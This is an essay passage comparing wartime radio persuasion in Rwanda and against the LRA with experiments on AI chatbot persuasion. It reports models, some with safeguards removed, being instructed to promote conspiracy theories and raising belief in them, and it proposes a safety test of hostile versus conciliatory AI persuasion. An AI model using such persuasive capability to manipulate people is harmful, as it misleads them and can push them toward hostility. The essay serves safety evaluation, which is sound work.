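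This suggests that believers may be willing to stop fighting even if they would never fight for the enemy. But the study cannot show that they are as willing as other recruits. Given the margin of error, believers could be anywhere from about a third as likely to twice as likely to go home as other recruits. Only 27 people switched sides, so the result on switching is also based on very few believers.

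Oppenheim and colleagues also report that believers were more likely to leave if their unit had taken goods from peasants by force, since this betrayed what they were fighting for. The idea is plausible, and broadcasters could use it by telling fighters about abuses by their own side. But only 6.5% of the sample reported such theft, so perhaps five people were both believers and witnesses to it. The estimated ratio for going home is over 40,000, and a ratio that large usually means that one of the categories was empty or nearly so. The study's finding that political training kept poorer recruits from leaving has the same problem.

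The survey asked about motives and experiences, not about responses to broadcasts. The Colombian government appealed to fighters and asked their relatives to do the same, but Oppenheim and colleagues write that it is unclear how well this worked. *Insurgent Defection in Civil War*, by the same researchers, draws lessons from Colombia for fighting the Islamic State (ISIS), which attracted recruits from across the world and presented itself as invincible. Many of the LRA messages, such as promises of forgiveness and news that home is safe, would mean little to recruits who left home by choice and do not think they have done wrong.

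Incitement also depends on what people already want. RTLM had its largest proportional effect on militia violence, and men who joined militias were probably more willing to attack than the average villager. If protective and inciting broadcasts both mainly move people who are already inclined to act, that partly supports the view that radio does little, because persuasion would then trigger existing motives rather than create new ones. It more strongly supports the view that circumstances decide radio's effect, because the number of people already inclined to leave or to kill differs from one conflict to another. Protective broadcasts have an unusually receptive audience in an army of captives, as incitement does where leaders have already recruited and armed young men.

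### The promise of a pardon

A fighter who wants to leave still has to believe that he will be safe. The Government of Uganda's *Amnesty Act* (2000) pardons any Ugandan who has taken part in a rebellion since January 1986. He has to report to a soldier, police officer, local leader, magistrate or priest, give up the rebellion, hand over any weapons, and obtain a certificate. If he is abroad, he can report to a Ugandan embassy or to an international organisation that has agreed to receive rebels. Once the LRA had scattered across three other countries, the pardon was useful only to fighters who could reach somewhere to report. Congolese and Central African abductees had no claim to it because they were not Ugandan.

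The Enough Project's *The End of Amnesty in Uganda* reports that the amnesty had covered 26,288 rebels from 29 groups by May 2012, including 12,971 from the LRA. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of interviews with 26 former commanders, amnesty was one of the three main things that drew them back, along with news of home and the chance of an education.

The law also allowed a single minister to end the pardon. The internal affairs minister, Hilary Onek, did so in May 2012 with *The Amnesty Act (Declaration of Lapse of the Operation of Part II)* (2012), which took effect on 23 May. He said rebels would now have to go through the courts, according to *UGANDA* (2012), by the humanitarian news agency IRIN. For the next year, any presenter who promised Ugandan fighters a pardon was promising something the law no longer guaranteed. The government restored the amnesty on 24 May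 2013, according to Invisible Children. IRIN's *Rebel amnesty reinstated in Uganda* (2013) reports that it was to last two years and excluded only top LRA commanders.

Fighters did not stop surrendering during the lapse. Ledio Cakaj and Paul Ronan report in Good Authority (2016) that 80% of the Ugandan men who left the LRA's fighting force in 2012 surrendered voluntarily, while soldiers killed or captured the rest. The amnesty was not in force for more than half of that year. But an annual figure cannot show whether surrenders slowed after May, and some fighters may not have known that the law had changed.

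Armand and colleagues measured the effect of hearing more radio messages, and their statistical method removed anything that affected a whole region in a given year, including a change in Ugandan law. They therefore claim too much when they describe their study as the first systematic evidence, using detailed local data, that an existing amnesty can bring rebels home. To measure what the amnesty added, they would have needed to test whether the same amount of airtime brought fewer people home while the amnesty had lapsed than before or after.

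Two prosecutions may have done more damage than the lapse. Uganda put Thomas Kwoyelo, a former mid-ranking officer, on trial, and Dominic Ongwen later went before the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Ugandan pardon covers punishment "by the State", so it could not protect anyone from the ICC. According to Cakaj and Ronan, Kony falsely warned his followers that the ICC would pursue everyone who left. Broadcasters could answer that the court had charged only a few commanders, but Kony could point to Ongwen, who had surrendered and was now in jail.

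A commander known as Achaye "Doctor" broke with Kony in late 2014 and took several confidants with him. He did not surrender, partly because he had heard what had happened to Ongwen. His group camped in a remote area on the border between DR Congo and the Central African Republic and began abducting and training Congolese boys. Achaye had already decided to leave Kony, so he needed a believable promise that he would not go to prison rather than a better appeal to his feelings. Without that promise, he formed another armed group instead of surrendering.

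### Pursuit and punishment

In October 2011 the United States sent 100 special forces soldiers to help the Ugandan army pursue the LRA. Cakaj and Ronan estimate that the number of LRA combatants fell from about 400 in 2010 to about 250 in 2013, mainly through defections. They found no public record of the operation killing or capturing any fighters after June 2014, and defections slowed considerably late that year. They conclude that, without military pressure, LRA members had little reason to risk the journey home. An Invisible Children employee had told Ross much the same about groups in Congo that soldiers had left alone for a year and a half or more.

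The decision rule for a fighter, *p* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *C* > *S*, shows why pursuit and persuasion might depend on each other. Suppose again that being home is worth 10 to him (*H*), the harm from getting caught is 20 (*C*), and staying is worth 0 (*S*). He leaves only if he thinks his chance of getting home safely, *p*, is above 67%. If pursuit by soldiers makes life in the bush so hard that staying is worth −5, the threshold falls to 50%. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 50% to 60% would therefore persuade him to leave only if soldiers were pursuing him.

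The evidence for this is mixed. In Colombia, fighters who felt more besieged by the army were no more likely to go home, although pressure made those who had joined out of economic need more likely to switch sides. Oppenheim and colleagues conclude that military pressure may not be a good way to get fighters to demobilise. But they compared fighters who had gone home with fighters the army had captured, who had presumably been under pressure too, so the comparison could hide much of the effect. In the LRA's case, Ongwen's transfer to The Hague came soon after the military campaign faded, so fear of prosecution could explain part of any slowdown in defections that continued after the transfer.

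Accounting for army presence did not change the messages' estimated effect, so the evidence does not show that radio needed soldiers nearby. But nobody can tell what the messages would have achieved if no army had been hunting the LRA anywhere in the region.

The LRA's punishments made getting caught worse. If this raises *C* from 20 to 35 and nobody is pursuing the group, the fighter has to be 78% sure of success before he leaves. But punishment can also make staying less attractive, as it did for Kony's bodyguard Odek. Once a fighter believes he may be killed even if he stays loyal, the threat of death for leaving deters him much less.

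A Rwandan who joined an attack in April 1994 faced few of these obstacles, because the authorities around him were organising the killing. In a country with working courts and police, an attacker has to fear arrest, so the Rwandan case does not show that harm is easier in general. This evidence best supports the view that a message's effect depends mainly on circumstances. Radio could inform people about the risks of acting, but governments, armies and armed groups largely determined those risks.

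### When humanitarians take sides

The support that made surrender possible also affected whom listeners trusted. In *Arriving Late, Studying After*, Ross describes how far Invisible Children moved from ordinary humanitarian work. Its early-warning network relied on the Congolese army, it helped Ugandan soldiers and their American advisers establish themselves in the region, and it used the broadcasts to disrupt the LRA. One of its managers said openly that the organisation did not claim to be neutral. Ross sees the same militarisation of humanitarian work in the word "defector".

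Some former fighters then joined the hunt for their old comrades. The seven who had fled Kony's inner circle in 2015 completed a reintegration course in Gulu and went back to help the American special forces track him. Ross asks whether people abducted as children should be fighting again for any side, and how victims of the LRA would feel about seeing its former members return in a new uniform. The practice also weakens the messages. A fighter who hears that he can go home and live in peace has reason to doubt it if men who left before him are back in the forest with guns. Civilians who already suspected that the broadcasts were coded signals between the Ugandan army and the LRA would have had more reason to think so.

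Ross did not measure how much trust the broadcasts lost, and some evidence points the other way. Cakaj and Ronan report that Odek and other recent escapees preferred to surrender to American soldiers because they feared the Ugandan authorities. The American military presence made leaving seem safer to them. They also said the messages had helped them decide.

Mega FM, the station in Gulu best known for bringing fighters home, grew out of Radio Freedom, which the Ugandan army had founded, according to Laker, a former war reporter. Its listeners in the bush must therefore have had reasons to distrust it. Voices they recognised may have mattered more than who owned the station, since a fighter can tell whether he is hearing his own mother. Cakaj and Ronan found that messages worked best when they were aimed at particular commanders and used recordings or photographs from relatives and recent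 defectors.

Military money also made the broadcasts vulnerable. For a year and a half, a station in Gulu gave former rebels a programme every other Monday to tell their stories and call on others to return. When American troops withdrew from the operation against the LRA, the funding stopped and the programme ended, for reasons unrelated to its audience. A peace broadcaster with a powerful sponsor can therefore lose its credibility or its funding because of what the sponsor does. RTLM depended on powerful sponsors too, but their power was part of its appeal, since they could reward or punish its listeners directly. This gives some support to the view that persuasion is better at harming than protecting, at least while the people in power want violence.

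### Broadcasting before, during and after the killing

RTLM had support from inside a government at war, *Musekeweya* began ten years later under rulers who wanted reconciliation, and Mega FM's appeals were consistent with the Ugandan government's amnesty. The state supported, or at least did not oppose, the most successful broadcasts of both kinds, so their success does not show what radio can do against a hostile government.

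Timing matters even if the state doesn't intervene. In the group of ten men with evenly spread thresholds, a peacemaker who reaches the instigator beforehand can prevent the whole attack. Once five men have joined, their thresholds no longer matter, and the peacemaker has to persuade the sixth man not to join. Once all ten have joined, he has to persuade people to stop, a different decision that Granovetter's simplest model leaves out. The peacemaker has fewer chances to prevent violence with each person who joins, so the view that persuasion harms more easily than it protects is strongest in the first hours of an attack. It is weaker in a long insurgency, where a fighter who ignores today's message can still leave next month.

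None of the studies of these broadcasts tested a protective station against a hate station during the killing. The LRA study comes closest, because people were dying throughout the campaign and Kony was telling his fighters not to believe what they heard. But he had only word of mouth, and his warnings aimed to keep people in the group rather than to recruit a whole population. The drama in eastern DR Congo and Bushnell's appeal in Burundi also aired during periods of violence, but nobody measured whether they reduced it.

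Colombia is another near case. When peace talks with the FARC collapsed in 2002, the army returned to areas the guerrillas had controlled and set up local transmitters for its own station, Colombia Estéreo, with soldiers as announcers. VICE's *How Radio Changed the Course of a 50-Year Civil War* describes a mixture of government publicity and military persuasion, meant to raise soldiers' morale, win over wary civilians and undermine the enemy. But the transmitters arrived along with raids, tanks and controls on food purchases, so a fall in the number of guerrillas could not be credited to radio alone. The station also belonged to one side of the war and was meant to help that side win, which is a different aim from persuading people to spare their neighbours.

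A proper test would need villages that could hear only the hate station, only the peace station, both, or neither. Hills could create these differences if the two transmitters stood in different places. Suppose that an average of 10 people per village joined attacks where neither station could be heard, 16 where only the hate station could, and 12 where both could. The peace station would then have kept four of the six extra people from joining. If the average was 9 where only the peace station could be heard, the same broadcasts would have kept only one person per village from joining. A study limited to places where nobody was inciting violence would therefore find that the peace station had little effect.

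## What the radio evidence means for assessing AI persuasion

Researchers could not have set up a hate station and a peace station in Rwanda to compare their effects. They can run a harmless version of that experiment with AI, by using the same system to argue either side and randomly assigning people to hear one or the other. Most experiments so far have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asked people for their opinions before and after a conversation. A few also measured what people did. None of those described here measured violence, so, like Paluck's study of *Musekeweya*, they provide only indirect evidence about it.

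### Into a conspiracy theory and out of it

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the method to theories that were still taking shape. Both studies are of protective uses, and they don't settle whether a chatbot could talk people into a conspiracy theory just as well.

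Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again after the conversation. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers differ from committed sceptics in many ways and a believer at 95 has little room to move up.

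The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The differences between the two directions in the first two rows are small enough to be chance. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards also made almost no difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. But the averages don't show that, with the safeguards removed, arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. The model's arguments for a theory made many people slightly more inclined to believe it, and its arguments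 against led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut its effect when promoting the theory by about two thirds, but barely changed its effect when debunking it. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, its effect fell to 64% of the standard model's. It still had an effect because a model can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

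The table omits a fourth model from the last experiment, GPT-5.2, because it followed the instruction to promote the theory only about a fifth of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A safety test therefore has to measure both what a model can do and what it will do when instructed.

In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had a much smaller effect. The share who would post in favour rose by about nine points with Claude and Grok, which was not statistically significant for either model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about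 what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. That would be reassuring in a society where neighbours look down on the false claim, but in Rwanda in April 1994 the same caution would have kept people quiet, because contradicting the claim was dangerous.

### Opinions and actions

Political persuasion by AI seems to depend heavily on how much information the AI gives. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that supplying information was a model's most effective strategy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used that strategy in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with human persuaders on ten questions of British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted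 with an AI about something non-political.

Elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped to choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI beat them by a further 4.6 points. The AI replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones.

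These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI's effects on people's actions are a better comparison with radio than its effects on their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To count as signing, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

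The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

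The radio evidence is consistent with this, as RTLM and the LRA messages both seem to have worked best on people who were already inclined to act. A developer that tests only whether its model changes opinions could miss the model's ability to get sympathisers to act, which may be more dangerous. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so these numbers cannot be applied to joining an attack or deserting an army.

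### Chatbots that speak for the other side

The nearest AI counterpart to *Musekeweya* is a set of five experiments on hostility between American political parties, reported in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026). Most of the 3,960 Democrats and Republicans who took part talked with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party.

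People are more willing to discuss a political disagreement with a chatbot than with a person. The average participant would accept almost ten minutes of thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation about immigration with a real opponent, but only five minutes to avoid the same conversation with a chatbot.

In another experiment, 679 Democrats either talked to a "Republican" chatbot about the environment, debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders. Their average warmth towards Republicans, which they then rated from 0 to 100, was 29 after the political conversation and 17 after either of the other activities, so neither chatting with an AI nor being entertained explains the difference. In a further experiment, participants had a real choice between spending three minutes with a supporter of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about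 death. After the political conversation, 67% chose the person, compared with 61% after the conversation about cats and dogs.

In the experiment designed to test whether the warmth lasted, the gain shrank from almost ten points to one after a week, and the remaining point was not statistically significant. When the researchers combined this result with an earlier follow-up, a small effect remained, mainly among the most committed partisans.

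The chatbots seem to have worked partly by correcting what people thought the other side believed. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. On a five-point scale, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the chatbot playing one averaged 3.1, so the chatbot also understated their concern, but Democrats' guesses had been even lower. Someone who started with an accurate guess and moved towards the chatbot's position would have become less accurate. Whether such a chatbot reduces or spreads a misperception therefore depends on what its audience believed beforehand. The same is true of group discussions of the kind that may have backfired in Congo.

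Participants in these AI experiments talked to the AI alone. *Musekeweya*'s listeners heard each other cheer, which may be why their perceptions of norms changed while most of their beliefs did not. A private chatbot can tell someone what their neighbours think, but the person can't see the neighbours agree. AI experiments have measured changes in belief but have hardly measured changes in perceived norms, where the effect in Paluck's study was strongest.

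### How safety rules treat persuasion

Leading AI developers publish rules that require extra safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. The companies disagree about whether these rules should cover persuasion.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tracked persuasion as a risk in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. It removed persuasion in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

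OpenAI did not say in that announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The last is the most likely, since most persuasion works slowly and people can change their minds again. The messages to the LRA, which took years to have their effect, support that reasoning. Rwanda is a serious exception, because most of the killing there took place within weeks and no later broadcast could undo it.

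The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the subjects it said it would research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The question may come up again, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The changes it describes concern security, monitoring and training, and respond mainly to worries about hacking.

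Google moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than harm from some other misuses, that society can defend itself, and that heavier security would hold back innovation.

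Google DeepMind (2026) also describes testing for manipulation by randomly assigning people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without explicit instructions, or a source that isn't AI, then measuring their attitudes and behaviour. Researchers record both how often a model manipulates people and how well the manipulation works, because GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that the two need to be distinguished.

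Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce it and assess the model again. Developers have legal as well as scientific reasons to assess manipulation. The code's chairs and vice-chairs describe it as a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of the most advanced models to deal with risks to society as a whole.

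### Does success at protecting show that a model could harm?

The views about radio suggest three positions on AI persuasion. The first is that a model that can talk people out of hostility can also talk them into it, so developers should count protective success as evidence of a dangerous capability. Costello and colleagues call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use", and their results for GPT-4o are the best evidence for this position. RTLM and the LRA messages had effects of similar size relative to their conflicts, which is weaker evidence for the same position.

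The best reply is that a protective message may succeed for reasons that do not apply to a harmful one. The facts usually support a model arguing against a conspiracy theory, which is why an instruction to be accurate hurt promotion much more than debunking. The LRA messages reached captives, many of whom wanted to leave. The "Republican" chatbot was correcting a real misperception. None of these advantages would help someone trying to start a massacre, although that person might have others, such as fear and a government's backing.

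This reply is right that a protective effect of 12 points does not imply a harmful effect of 12 points. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore protective results, because the advantage of accuracy depended on an instruction that a malicious user would leave out. Evidence that persuasion can protect people is a good reason to test whether it can also harm them, but it cannot replace that test. A failure to protect is not reassuring either, since the Congolese talk show was meant to make people more tolerant and had the opposite effect.

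### Who controls the channel?

The second position is that harm depends on who controls the means of communication and on the situation, so we learn little from a score for persuasive ability. Both RTLM and the LRA messages had powerful backers. Writing about AI, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that people outside a paid study may not spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot. They add that the companies that supply the models could gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

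A simple formula shows the strength of this position:

expected harm = people reached × share persuaded × harm done by each person persuaded

Suppose one model persuades 10% of the 10,000 people it reaches, and another persuades 5% of the million it reaches. If each person persuaded does the same harm, the second model causes 50 times as much harm, but a ranking by persuasive ability would place it below the first.

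But the formula also provides the best reply, which is that doubling the share of people persuaded doubles the harm, whatever the reach and the situation. The harm can more than double where people wait for others to act first, because one extra recruit may bring in several more. The developer also cannot count on keeping control of the channel. If a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) get out, the model would keep its ability to persuade, and Google's framework warns that other people may be able to remove its safeguards.

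Circumstances can also change faster than anyone can test a model. RTLM attracted its audience with music and gossip before the genocide began, and a test of the station's influence in 1993 would have been useful in April 1994. A score is therefore most useful when developers measure it early and combine it with information about reach, safeguards and local tensions. Google's phrase "identified high stakes contexts" at least reflects this, but someone still has to identify those contexts in time.

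### Can protective uses make up for harmful ones?

The third position is that protective use offsets harmful use, so regulators should care about the net effect. If the same models spread and correct falsehoods, banning or weakening them could do more harm than good. Costello and colleagues provide some support for this position, finding that debunking affected what people said they would share far more than promotion did. They suggest that debunking may have an advantage where chatbots of both kinds compete. After the model with its safeguards removed had promoted a theory, the researchers also told participants that it had misled them and had another copy of the model rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started.

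The best reply is that the harm and the protection may reach different people. In the experiment, researchers admitted the deception to every misled participant and corrected it immediately. Outside a laboratory, many people would never see a correction. If promotion raises belief by 13.6 points and a correction lowers it by 19.2, the correction has to reach 71% of the people misled (13.6 ÷ 19.2) to bring average belief back to where it was. The other 29% would still believe what they had been told, and that may be enough people for an attack.

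People also might not know that they needed correcting. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied.

The timing of persuasion matters as much as its reach, because people can correct a false belief later but can't reverse a death. A year with equal amounts of protective and harmful persuasion may therefore still end badly if the harmful persuasion comes first. A net effect can also hide losses behind gains that don't make up for them, as when a thousand Americans feel slightly warmer towards the other party while one village turns on its neighbours.

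This position is still right that a fair assessment has to count the benefits. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with the persuasion it replaces, and much political campaigning is already misleading. But nobody has properly tested the assumption that opposing influences offset each other. None of these experiments exposed people to rival AIs arguing for opposite sides over months.

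### A test in both directions

A better test would compare harmful and protective persuasion by the same model, on the same people and the same kinds of behaviour. It should not stir up hostility between real ethnic or political groups. It could instead use choirs, chess clubs and running clubs, whose members know each other but have no enemy group.

Suppose researchers recruit 400 clubs of ten members and pair each with a club of strangers from another town. Every club receives points worth a little money. Each member decides privately whether to give points to the other club, leave it alone, or spend one point to destroy three of the other club's. Destroying points stands in for violence because it hurts strangers and costs the attacker something. At the end, the researchers replace any points the clubs have lost or spent, so no club is worse off.

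The researchers would randomly assign 100 clubs to each of four conditions.

| Condition | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks for members' views of the other club but takes no side |
| Conciliatory | Argues for leaving the other club alone or sharing with it |
| Hostile | Argues for destroying the other club's points |
| Both | Argues one side and then the other, in random order |

Conversations in every experimental condition should open with the same question. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), an experiment on Americans' willingness to help immigrants, did this so that the effect of merely raising the subject would not be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot's argument. The AI should also write roughly the same amount in every condition, because the amount of information it gives affects how persuasive it is.

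In half the clubs, members would talk to the AI alone. In the other half, they would use a shared chat where they could read each other's replies. Comparing the two would show how much of the effect comes from seeing how others react, which Paluck's design could not show. The neutral group chats would show what happens when people simply discuss the other club, which the Congolese experiment suggests may be harmful.

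The researchers would then measure several outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Personal belief | Whether the other club would destroy our points if it could |
| Descriptive norm | How many of the other nine members will choose to destroy points |
| Prescriptive norm | How many of them would disapprove of doing so |
| Private behaviour | What the member chooses to do with the points |
| Dissent | Whether anyone objects when the researchers propose a joint attack |
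| Leaving | Whether members give up part of their payment to quit a club that votes to attack |

The two questions about norms have correct answers, because the researchers also know what the other nine members chose and thought. They could therefore check whether the AI gave people a more accurate picture of their club or a false one.

Evaluators should first run the test on the model as the public would use it and count how often it follows the hostile instruction. Then they should repeat it with the safeguards removed. The first run measures the risk from ordinary users, and the second shows what the model could do for someone able to remove the safeguards.

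### Reading the results

In one hypothetical result, 30% of members destroy points in the neutral condition, 42% in the hostile one and 22% in the conciliatory one. The hostile AI has added 12 percentage points and the conciliatory AI has removed 8, so harm looks stronger. But the persuasion rate counts only people who were not already acting as the message urged. Of every 100 members, 70 would have held back in the neutral condition, and the hostile AI won over 12 of them, or 17%. The other 30 would have destroyed points, and the conciliatory AI won over 8 of them, or 27%. By this measure, protection looks stronger. The researchers would have to choose their measure in advance, because otherwise they could report either result.

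The condition with both arguments helps show whether protection offsets harm. In this example, the hostile AI adds twelve points, and adding the conciliatory argument removes nine of them. If nobody were arguing for an attack, the conciliatory argument would remove only eight points.

Even 4,000 people might be too few. Club members resemble one another, and if the correlation between their answers is 0.05, ten of them provide about as much information as seven unconnected people. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points between any two conditions. It would reliably detect a gap between the hostile and conciliatory effects only if that gap were at least about 12 points, because the calculation combines the errors of three groups and counts the neutral group's error twice. The gap in the example is 4 points, so the researchers could easily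 miss it and conclude that the effects are equal. To reliably detect a gap of 5 points, they would need about 17,000 people across the three conditions, or fewer if they also measured behaviour before the conversation. A small study that finds "no significant difference" between harm and protection would therefore be very weak evidence that the two are equal.

The effects might also fade. If they faded as they did in the British policy experiments, the 12 extra points would shrink to fewer than 2 after ten months, too few to detect. The researchers could instead hold a conversation every month for six months, much as Paluck's team returned each month with new episodes. The clubs could then play again six months after the last conversation, against new opponents and without the AI.

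Such a delay is possible only because the stakes are so low. Costello and colleagues had to correct the conspiracy theories at once, so they could not find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted. An ethics board might let people go on thinking badly of an unknown chess club for half a year if they could withdraw at any time and learned the truth at the end, but it should not allow the same with a real minority.

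### What no harmless test could show

Destroying a stranger's points is much easier than killing a neighbour, and quitting a game is very different from escaping from an armed group through the forest. A model that doubled the number of attacks in the game might have no effect on real violence. A model might also increase real violence without changing how people play, since people who wouldn't bother to attack for points might attack someone if they thought their children were in danger.

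The clubs also have no war, no militia and no officials who reward attackers. The researchers could add a rule that pays members for attacking, and another that protects those who refuse, to see how far the AI's effect depends on such rules. But participants would know they could go home afterwards. They would also be listening because they were paid to, whereas RTLM and *Musekeweya* had to attract listeners.

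The effect on the few people most likely to become violent would be the hardest to measure. If one person in a thousand could be talked into a real attack, a test with 4,000 participants would include about four such people. Their choices would barely change the average, and no researcher could ethically try to identify them by persuading them to attack.
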